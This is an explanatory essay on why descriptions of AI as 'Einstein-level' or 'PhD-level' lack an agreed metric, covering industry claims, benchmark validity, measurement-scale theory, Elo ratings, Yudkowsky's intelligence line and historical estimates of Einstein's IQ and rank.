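# Measuring AI Against Human Genius: Why "Einstein-Level" Has No Agreed Metric

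## What people mean when they compare AI with Einstein

"Einstein-level", "PhD-level" and "genius" are informal descriptions of how able an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Each places the system level with, above or below a kind of person whom listeners already regard as clever. Albert Einstein usually stands for the top of the range. Johnston (2026), in *Einstein’s bastards*, a column about an AI agent for students that its maker had named Einstein, remarks that Einstein's name is a synonym for intelligence. No agreed scale gives any of these descriptions a value. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, two terms that often accompany them, have no universally agreed threshold either, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes. AGI means AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks about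 as well as people do, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that.

### The claims and their wording

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the prospect of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The phrase summarizes his definition of a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. The system works on its own at tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

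Retellings have changed Amodei's wording. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives the phrase as a "country of Einsteins sitting in a data center" in *The Einstein AI model*. Fortune (2026) wrote of a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had invited readers to imagine 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". These descriptions are very different, since a good library comes close to containing the laureates' knowledge without being more capable than any of them.

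Another comparison uses school years. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* that AI went from roughly preschooler to roughly "smart high-schooler" abilities in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027. A ranking of children by age can't support that forecast, which treats the gap between preschool and high school as a fixed amount that can be added again. Only some types of scale allow that. Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticizes him for conceding this while still basing his argument on the comparison.

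OpenAI's executives have preferred to compare AI with academic ranks. *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company billed GPT-5 in 2025 as having PhD-level intelligence. In November 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, went further at a conference in Abu Dhabi, saying that AI had mostly been less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year and was now "mostly smarter than them". Kevin Weil, as head of OpenAI's science team, had been more guarded in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* summarises an interview in which he called the models "better than 90% of grad students" and said they were at the frontier of human abilities, but did not think they could yet make a groundbreaking discovery. He added that speeding up science does not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field".

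Some people put a number on the comparison. "So many percent of an Einstein" is a generic phrase with no identifiable author. IBTimes UK's *Is GPT-5 as Smart as Einstein?* reports a similar comparison by the analyst Bill Staikos, who speculates that GPT-5 might have an IQ-equivalent of 1600, ten times the 160 that popular accounts credit to Einstein. The same article cites an estimate of about 155 for GPT-4. By the same division, GPT-4 was 97% of an Einstein, yet Aschenbrenner placed that model at the level of a smart high-schooler. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* paraphrases Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field. He does not specify what would be measured to get that figure.

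### Four readings of "Einstein-level"

People who compare AI with Einstein use the same words to mean four different things: a score on mental tests, a rank among people, the ability to make a certain kind of discovery, and the amount of valuable work produced.

If "Einstein-level" means a test score, an Einstein-level system is one that gets the marks Einstein would have got. Test scores are the easiest measure to find. Staikos's 1600 only resembles a test score, but there are actual results for GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Decoder gives scores of 39% for GPT-4, about 70% for human experts and, according to OpenAI, 92% for GPT-5.2.

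A rank depends on the comparison group. Weil's remark ranks AI against graduate students, and Altman's ranks it against the world's best scientists. A test score alone does not establish a rank. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, well above the experts' average, but readers cannot tell from an average how many individual experts would score higher.

Wolf's essay is about discovery, and it draws on his own career. He was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but when he started a PhD he found that he was a "pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre researcher". He could not invent anything that was not already in a book, except useless variations on known theory. He concludes that exams reward answers somebody already has, while science advances when a person asks a question that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. His examples include Copernicus, who put the sun at the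 centre against everything the scholars of his day believed, and Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who proposed using CRISPR to edit genes when biologists had long regarded it as a bacterial immune system. Wolf thinks it is a mistake to picture Einstein as a top-10% student extrapolated upwards, and he points out that Einstein failed the ETH Zurich entrance exam at his first attempt. One man's career is thin evidence about what AI systems can or cannot do, but it does show that a person can excel at exams and still struggle to make discoveries.

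The words "of a certain kind" matter because Wolf does not count every new result. He excludes "move 37", with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016, because it was a brilliant answer to a problem that the rules of Go already defined. For him, the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing a game as good as Go. He also expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this would not qualify either. Others define the standard by a particular discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. 张 (2026) reported this proposal in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

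Amodei's millions of copies would increase the amount of valuable work done. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a calendar year, and at a hundred times human speed they would do a hundred million. This calculation measures only volume, and Wolf's counter-image, "a country of yes-men on servers", could have as many inhabitants working just as fast. Weil's point about accelerating science also concerns the amount of valuable work, since a great deal of useful research doesn't reimagine anything.

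A system can meet one of these standards and miss another. In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI, including Weil, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found the solutions in old research papers, and the OpenAI staff deleted their posts. The model had discovered nothing new, but its work had some value because a researcher who learns that an answer already exists doesn't have to spend months finding it again. Weil later made the same argument, according to The Decoder.

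### Capability, achievement and what tests measure

The GPT-5 episode concerned achievement, meaning what a system has done. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. People who talk about AI and genius shift between the two, partly because the public knows Einstein by his achievements and AI systems largely by their test results. Calling an AI system "Einstein-level" therefore often means comparing its capability with Einstein's achievements.

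The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, shows why it is worth distinguishing an achievement from a capability, even when the achievement is enormous. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a mathematical argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. Two weeks later, Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still wrote of a "claim", which is cautious given that all the checkers would have to miss the same error. But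 a valid proof is an achievement of Alpöge and Claude together. Judging Claude's capability from it would require knowing how much of the thinking Alpöge supplied, how many attempts failed, and how Claude does on other problems of similar difficulty.

Achievements can also look harder than they were. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in January 2026 about the Erdős problems, a large collection of mathematical questions left by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians have never studied many of them systematically, so when an AI solves one that is 50 years old, people may not have spent 50 years trying to solve it.

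A benchmark measures capability with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems under the same conditions. A score on GPQA, for example, is the percentage of a particular list of questions answered correctly, not a percentage of human ability, and the choice of questions strongly affects the score. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions across many subjects, left out any question that a leading AI model answered correctly in pre-testing (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The 2.7% did not show what fraction of an expert's ability GPT-4o had, because the way the questions were selected had guaranteed a low score.

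A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or scientific creativity, and its construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that property. People disagree about the construct before they disagree about the test. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, many equate intelligence with ability and general intelligence with a broad set of abilities. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, takes a narrower view. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* ties intelligence to how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A score of 92% on GPQA is fairly direct evidence of intelligence if the word means ability, but under Chollet's definition the score might reflect a great deal of prior study.

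The term "PhD-level" has the same problem. Universities award doctorates for original research, while GPQA consists of questions with known answers. A high score is good evidence of PhD-level knowledge but weak evidence of the ability to earn the degree, as Wolf's own experience illustrates.

A score also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. On GPQA, the baseline is the experts' 70%. It largely determines how to interpret the 92%, which would have been a sign of weakness if the experts had scored 99%.

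Baselines on a single test can also mislead because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, performing far above people in some tasks and below them in others. Kannegieter observed in 2024 that a typical high-schooler cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but will almost certainly not invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. Models at the time could write the verse but sometimes made the other two mistakes, so the label "high-schooler" underrated their verse and overrated their legal work. Many examples of this sort no longer apply to later models, but it is less clear whether the unevenness itself will disappear. Understanding AI speculates that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, leaving systems that solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Yann LeCun, formerly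 Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar complaint about self-driving cars when Elon Musk hailed the proof as superintelligence.

### Quantity, reference point and procedure

Others can check a comparison between an AI system and a person only if it specifies three things. The first is a quantity, such as the share of questions answered correctly, a rank, a count of discoveries of a defined kind, or hours of useful work. The second is a reference point, which is a person or group with a known value on that quantity. The third is a procedure for obtaining both values, including the version of the system, the tasks, the help it may use and the scoring method. Musk's post did not describe any part of a procedure. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he neither identified the model he had in mind nor presented specific evidence.

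The other claims supply the parts unevenly:

| Claim as worded | Quantity | Reference point | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner (Amodei) | "Pure intelligence", with examples such as proving unsolved theorems | A laureate, across most relevant fields | None, though the examples suggest some tests |
| Better than 90% of grad students (Weil, in The Decoder) | Rank, though he does not name the ability ranked | Graduate students | None for the rank itself |
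| 92% on GPQA against about 70% (The Decoder) | Share of questions answered correctly | Human experts | The same question set for both |
| IQ-equivalent of 1600 (Staikos, in IBTimes UK) | IQ | Einstein's reported 160 | Speculation |
| 1,000 times smarter (Wang, paraphrased by Hindustan Times) | Not stated | Humans, in every field | None |

The GPQA comparison is the closest to complete, but also the least exciting, because it covers only one set of questions and one group of experts. Amodei's reference point, a Nobel laureate, is less firm than it looks because three of the five fields he names (mathematics, programming and engineering) have no Nobel Prize. A tester would first have to decide whose performance in those fields counts as equivalent to a laureate's.

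## What a percentage requires of a scale

A percentage comes from dividing one number by another, and it is meaningful only if the result doesn't depend on the scale used. A 5-kilometer walk is 50 percent of a 10-kilometer walk, and the percentage is the same if both are measured in miles. Dividing two temperatures or two IQ scores gives different answers depending on where the scale's zero is set.

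### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem in *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946), which distinguished four types of scale. On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The other three types matter for comparisons of ability.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which mineralogists rank from 1 to 10 by seeing which mineral scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Mineralogists could renumber diamond as 50 without contradicting any scratch test.

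On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the position of zero is arbitrary. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as warming from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both rises are 18 degrees. Percentages, however, differ between the two scales. A temperature of 10°C looks like 50 percent of 20°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68, so the lower is 74 percent of the higher.

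A ratio scale has a unit and a true zero, which means that zero is the absence of the quantity being measured. Examples are length, counts and temperature in kelvins, which starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, the cooler of the two temperatures is 97 percent of the warmer. Changing the unit of a ratio scale multiplies every value by the same number, so the percentages do not change. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces a later version of Stevens's classification, lists "percent variation" only under ratio scales.

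Statisticians have argued about this scheme since Stevens proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson objected that people who designed statistical software around it were ignoring both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. They object to the scheme as a guide to statistical practice. Their objection doesn't justify the 50 percent figure, which no longer holds when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

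Test scores often look like ratio scales because they start at zero. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, mentions a year of the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. The points have a true zero, but it is not the zero of mathematical ability, because entrants who scored nothing could still do a great deal of mathematics. GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions, has a similar problem. GPT-5.2's 92% is 2.4 times GPT-4's 39%. But each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Measured from that baseline, GPT-5.2 scored 67 points and GPT-4 scored 14, a ratio of 4.8.

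IQ is further from a ratio scale than either of these. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most modern tests, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 80 therefore means a result 1.33 standard deviations below average, and an IQ of 160 means one 4 standard deviations above. An IQ of 80 is not half of an IQ of 160, because the procedure doesn't identify a point of no intelligence and the average of 100 is a choice. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two results would be scored 367 and 900, and the lower score would be 41 percent of the higher instead of 50. With an average of zero, the percentage would be negative.

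IQ may not even be an interval scale. Stevens's classification puts standard scores, which include IQ, at the interval level with a question mark. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a philosophical history of IQ testing, takes up the psychologist Ken Richardson's description of test construction as "a reformatting exercise", which turns teachers' rankings of pupils into rankings by score. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) points out that because IQ tests only rank people, they have an upper limit, and nobody can score 500. The scale therefore doesn't extend to the "IQ-equivalent of 1600" that one analyst proposed for GPT-5.

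An interval scale does support one kind of percentage, a share of the distance between two fixed points. For example, 15°C is halfway between 10°C and 20°C, and it is still halfway in Fahrenheit. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a second jump as big as the one from preschooler to high-schooler needs a scale of at least this type.

### A chess player at 50, 63 and 0.03 percent

Chess has a better scale than IQ. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. With a win worth 1 point and a draw worth half a point, a player's expected score in one game is

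1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings expect half a point each. A player 400 points behind expects 1 point for every 10 that the opponent gets.

Suppose someone asks what percentage of a 2800-rated player, roughly a world champion, a 1400-rated player amounts to. The rating difference D is 1,400, so D/400 is 3.5. Since 10 to the power of 3.5 is about 3,162, the weaker player is expected to score about 1 point in 3,163 games.

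| What one divides | 1400 player | 2800 player | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo ratings | 1,400 | 2,800 | 50% |
| Elo ratings after everyone gains 1,000 points | 2,400 | 3,800 | 63% |
| Expected points in 10,000 games between them | about 3 | about 9,997 | about 0.03% |

Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. The rise from 50 to 63 percent is therefore an artifact of where the ratings start. The 0.03 percent stays the same, but it is only the share of the points the 1400 player would be expected to score against the other player, not a comparison of how much chess they know. It is also an extrapolation, because players that far apart seldom meet in serious games.

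Chess ratings also allow percentages of the distance between two points on the scale. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A player rated 1,400 has covered 600 of those 2,082 points, or 29 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that percentage, but anyone quoting it has to name both ends of the range.

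### The same progress, linear and exponential

Even the 29 percent depends on the choice to use Elo points. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. In this statistical model of contests, the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Strength is a ratio scale, since a player with zero strength would never win. On that scale, the player rated 1400 has covered 0.02 percent of the way from beginner to record instead of 29 percent. Both scales come from the same model and predict the same results.

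The choice of scale also determines what progress looks like. Ord notes that papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, which is roughly right in Elo points, but that the improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. By AI Impacts' dates, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from 1300 to 2800 Elo. Spread evenly, that is 37.5 points a year. The odds of beating a fixed opponent would then grow 24 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of more than 5,000 over the whole period.

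Expected score against a 2800-rated player is a third way to measure the program's progress. It starts at 0.02 percent. After twenty years the program is rated 2050, exactly halfway from its starting rating to 2800, and its expected score is 1.3 percent. After another twenty years its expected score is 50 percent. Someone who followed only its results against 2800-rated players would have seen almost no progress for the first twenty years and then rapid progress.

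If a measure grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially and its logarithm rises in a straight line. Ord thinks choosing a scale is a separate problem from disagreement over what intelligence is, and a much less familiar one. People could agree completely on which AI systems are more intelligent than others and still have no agreed way to assign numbers to them. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If the resources themselves were the measure, each step would be a tenfold gain, but both scales would rank the models in the same order.

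A change of scale can even turn an infinite quantity into an ordinary one. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average, one that gets 99 percent right fails once in 100, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails once in 1,000. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but makes the time between failures ten times as long. At 100 percent, that time is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

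The systems still rank in the same order on any of these scales. Ord also shows that if a measure would grow to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm would too, so a forecast of that kind does not depend on which of the two is plotted. But growth that is exponential on one scale may not be exponential on another, so a claim that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially is incomplete unless it names the scale.

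### The line from village idiot to Einstein

The best-known picture of AI and Einstein is a line without a scale, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used to draw in his lectures. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that people usually imagine intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they only deal with other humans. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and continues far to the right. He argues that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny "in the space of brain designs" because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

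Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and expected to find a computer the size of a planet on the right. But the two men may have had different axes in mind. Brain anatomy could put Einstein next to the village idiot, while contributions to physics put him far away. Comparing the sizes of two gaps also requires an interval scale, and the line has no units.

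In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander restates Yudkowsky's argument and lists several axes that Yudkowsky's supporters have suggested: evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and performance on various tasks. They argue that on all of these, the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial.

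Performance is the doubtful item on that list. AI Impacts argues that on tasks people care about, the human range is large relative to the space below it. It cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, similarly argues that on many cognitive tasks the typical practitioner seems much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. AI Impacts concedes that there is no good overall metric for comparing species, and that large gaps in output might reflect training or traits other than intelligence.

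Similar brains are weak evidence of similar ability. AI Impacts notes that runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In its more extreme example, brain-dead people often have much the same brain architecture as everyone else, but no one concludes that an AI at a dead person's level would be easy to improve to a living person's. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better.

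People have also read the line as a forecast that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost at once, because the distance between them is tiny. When language models instead spent years somewhere in between, an X user wrote that the chart was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but added that it was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. When readers disagreed about what he had conceded, he clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he had not meant to say anything about how much room there is above Einstein.

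This clarification makes time the axis of the line. Years are a ratio scale, so the 7 percent is a valid calculation and comes to about five years. The two ends are hard to date, because a model with uneven abilities does not reach the level of any particular person on any particular day.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The ends of the human range are easier to date for single tasks. AI Impacts found that chess programs played at beginner level almost from the start and then took about 49 years to become superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for draughts, or checkers. In the strategy video game StarCraft, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts,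 2020).

AI improved much faster at sorting photographs into categories. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) estimates that programs took 3 years to go from untrained to trained human level.

| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the range | Years to cross it |
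|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 |
| Go | 0 to 19 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 4 | about 38 |
| ImageNet | more than 14 | 3 |

The numbers in the last column are large for the board games and small only for ImageNet. They would all be small if the human range were a sliver near the left of a long line, as Yudkowsky pictured it. ImageNet's human range is also narrower than the others, since it runs from an untrained person to a trained one rather than from a beginner to a world champion.

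These figures are decent evidence that AI doesn't always cross the human range quickly, but they don't establish how wide the range is, because the time a crossing takes also depends on computer speed and how many people were working on the problem. AI Impacts warns that most of its cases are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that human variation alone implies very little about the pace of AI. It also notes that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

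### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Everyone who argues about the spacing on Yudkowsky's line assumes that intelligence belongs on a line, which Togelius doubts. He thinks that debates about runaway AI often treat intelligence as a single number that can be arbitrarily high, whereas people ordinarily recognize several somewhat independent mental abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, goes further. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and holds that any reduction of this to a single line is arbitrary. AI systems make the problem worse because their abilities can be uneven even within one subject.

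The most ambitious attempt to produce a single number anyway is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores a system by its expected performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. But which environments count as simple depends on the choice of reference computer. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a different choice can completely reorder the systems and put almost any behavior near the top.

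Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* sets out in detail an argument by the psychologist Joel Michell that applies even to a single ability such as mathematics. Differences between lengths vary only in amount, so the step from 1 cm to 2 cm is the same kind of thing as the step from 2 cm to 4 cm, only smaller. On a mathematics test, however, moving from easy questions to moderate ones requires different knowledge and strategies than moving from moderate questions to very hard ones. Michell concludes that the two improvements differ in kind, so neither is larger than the other. On his view, mathematical ability is ordinal by nature, and better measurement would not help because there is no fact about the relative size of the steps to discover.

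Larroulet Philippi has two replies. The first is that Michell's argument proves too much, because it implies that mathematical ability isn't even ordinal. If the ability is just the collection of things a person can do, then two students can't be ranked when each can solve problems the other can't. This is common among students, and normal among AI systems because their abilities are uneven. The second reply is that many psychologists treat an ability as an underlying property that helps explain why people get some questions right and others wrong, rather than as a collection of skills. Such a property might be a quantity even though the questions that reveal it are very mixed.

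Optimists about measuring intelligence often cite temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat was a quantity, because putting two hot bodies together doesn't make a greater heat the way laying two rods end to end makes a greater length. Early thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, responded to air pressure as well as temperature. Getting from there to the kelvin took centuries. A contribution to Times Higher Education argues that nothing in principle prevents us from measuring intelligence, and that somebody would only have to establish a convention for units of "logical work".

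Horsepower is another example. In the 1780s James Watt wanted to tell customers how many horses his steam engines would replace, so he set the output of one horse at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute. Real horses vary a great deal, but that no longer matters to people who use the unit.

### What a convention must deliver

A convention can set the size of a unit, as Watt's choice of horse did, but it can't make amounts add up. Amounts of power add up whatever the unit. Lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot takes the same work whether a horse or an engine does it, and two engines on the same job can do twice as much in a minute as one. Engineers could therefore replace horsepower with the watt without changing which engine had 50 percent of the power of another.

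Temperatures do not add up like this, which shows that there is more than one way to establish that something is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi describes how scientists gradually justified treating temperature as one. They protected their instruments from outside influences such as air pressure, connected temperature to other quantities, and used the readings to make predictions that were approximately right. Elo ratings pass a small test of the same kind. If A scores 10 points for every 1 that B scores, and B does the same against C, the ratings predict that A will score 100 for every 1 that C scores. Games between A and C can check this. If the results kept contradicting the prediction, equal differences in rating would no longer mean anything, although the ranking might still hold.

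IQ testing has made much less progress of this kind. Akbay contrasts it with thermometry, where better instruments improved the understanding of temperature, which in turn led to better instruments. IQ researchers mostly checked tests against other tests or against the school judgments that the tests were built to match. The contents and format of the best-known tests have barely changed in a century. Michell responds to the temperature argument by saying that one success does not show that every property with degrees is a quantity. That is correct, but it doesn't show that intelligence isn't a quantity either. Larroulet Philippi leaves the burden of proof with the optimists, who still lack detailed quantitative theories for most human attributes.

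In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes to start by ranking AI systems with a relation such as "is at least as capable as" and checking whether it obeys the rules that numbers obey. If system A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Any two systems must also be comparable. A ranking that reverses when a tester swaps one reasonable set of tasks for another fails as a ranking, so it can't support a percentage.

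Showing that a scale has equal steps requires evidence from outside the test. A ten-point gain should correspond to the same change in something else, such as the time a system needs to learn a new skill, whether the system starts from a low score or a high one. The intelligence researcher James Flynn, in Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007), thinks that even a purely relative scale can sometimes support approximate judgments about what people can do in the real world, if scores are linked strongly enough to those abilities. Such a scale would be useful, but calling one system "half as intelligent" as another would still require a true zero.

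For a unit of logical work to behave like Watt's unit, two problems together would have to take the sum of the work each takes alone, regardless of who solves them or in what order. But solving one problem often makes the next one easier, and someone who remembers the answer hardly has to work at all.

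## Whether Einstein can serve as a unit

Einstein could serve as a unit, as the horse did for Watt, if he had a value on some quantity that testers can also measure in other people and in machines. People have looked for that value in test scores, other physicists' opinions, publication records and the history of physics.

### Test scores

Nobody has found a record of Einstein taking an IQ test, although popular accounts give him an IQ of 160. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905, the year of Einstein's most famous papers, and designed it to pick out schoolchildren who needed extra help. David Wechsler's test for adults, the ancestor of the ones psychologists use most today, came out in 1939, when Einstein was 60.

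Einstein graduated from the Zurich Polytechnic, now ETH Zurich, in 1900 with an average of 4.91 out of 6, behind three classmates. One of them was Marcel Grossmann, who later helped him with the mathematics of general relativity. A unit defined by those marks would place Grossmann above Einstein.

Some psychologists have estimated IQs for people who never took a test. Catharine Cox, a psychologist at Stanford, published the best-known set in 1926, covering 301 eminent people. Einstein is not among them, because Cox only included people born between 1450 and 1850. An IQ was then a person's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a six-year-old who could do what an average twelve-year-old does had an IQ of 200. Cox and her fellow raters estimated each person's mental age from biographical evidence, such as the age at which they learned to read, early letters and school reports.

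This method partly measures how much evidence survives. If raters know almost nothing about a childhood, they have no grounds for calling it exceptional, and the estimate stays near average. Cox noticed that her estimates rose with the amount of evidence and corrected them upwards, but no correction can recover what a child did. Biographers also collect stories of early brilliance because they know what their subjects went on to achieve. Cox's corrected figures include 190 for Newton and 210 for Goethe. On a modern IQ scale, about one person in nine trillion would score 210 or higher, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

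Suppose that Einstein's IQ really was 160 on a modern scale. The bell curve then gives the number of people who would match him:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it | Number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

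If Einstein's IQ was 160, a quarter of a million living people would be at his level. Either 160 is far too low, or IQ tests don't measure what made him rare. Raising his score doesn't help much, because the scale ends at about 195, the expected score of the top person in the world.

No IQ test has data anywhere near a score of 195. The fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, for example, got its norms from 2,200 Americans, and its scores stop at 160. The best person in a sample of that size would be expected to score about 150, and it would take about fourteen such samples to expect one person to reach 160. Scores near the top therefore come from extending the bell curve beyond the people tested. The meaning of 160 also varies between tests. On the Cattell III B, which Mensa has used in Britain, the standard deviation is 24 instead of 15, and about 1 person in 161 scores 160 or more.

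### Landau's ranking

Experts can compare scientists without testing them. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who won the Nobel Prize in 1962, ranked physicists on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, report that he put Newton at 0, Einstein at 0.5, founders of quantum mechanics such as Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac at 1, and ordinary physicists at 5. He gave himself 2.5 and later improved it to 2.

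Each full step is a tenfold drop in achievement. This makes the ranking one of the few sources for a literal percentage of Einstein, because a physicist of rank r has achieved 10^(0.5 − r) times as much as he did:

| Physicist | Rank | Percentage of an Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 316% |
| Einstein | 0.5 | 100% |
| Bohr, Dirac | 1 | 32% |
| Landau, later rating | 2 | 3.2% |
| Landau, first rating | 2.5 | 1% |
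| An everyday physicist | 5 | 0.003% |

On this scale, one Einstein equals about 32,000 everyday physicists. The arithmetic is exact but relies on imprecise ranks. If Landau rounded to the nearest half step, Einstein's true rank could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and Bohr's from 0.75 to 1.25. Bohr would then be between 10 and 100 percent of an Einstein.

Newton's rank is also in doubt. The Linda Hall Library puts him at 1, level with Bohr and Dirac, which would make him 32 percent of an Einstein instead of 316 percent. Vitaly Ginzburg, who worked with Landau on the theory of superconductivity, gives the account closest to the source. In *A Tribute by Vitaly Ginzburg* (2004), he confirms the tenfold steps and Einstein's 0.5 but leaves Newton out, and he writes that Landau classified physicists "by way of a joke".

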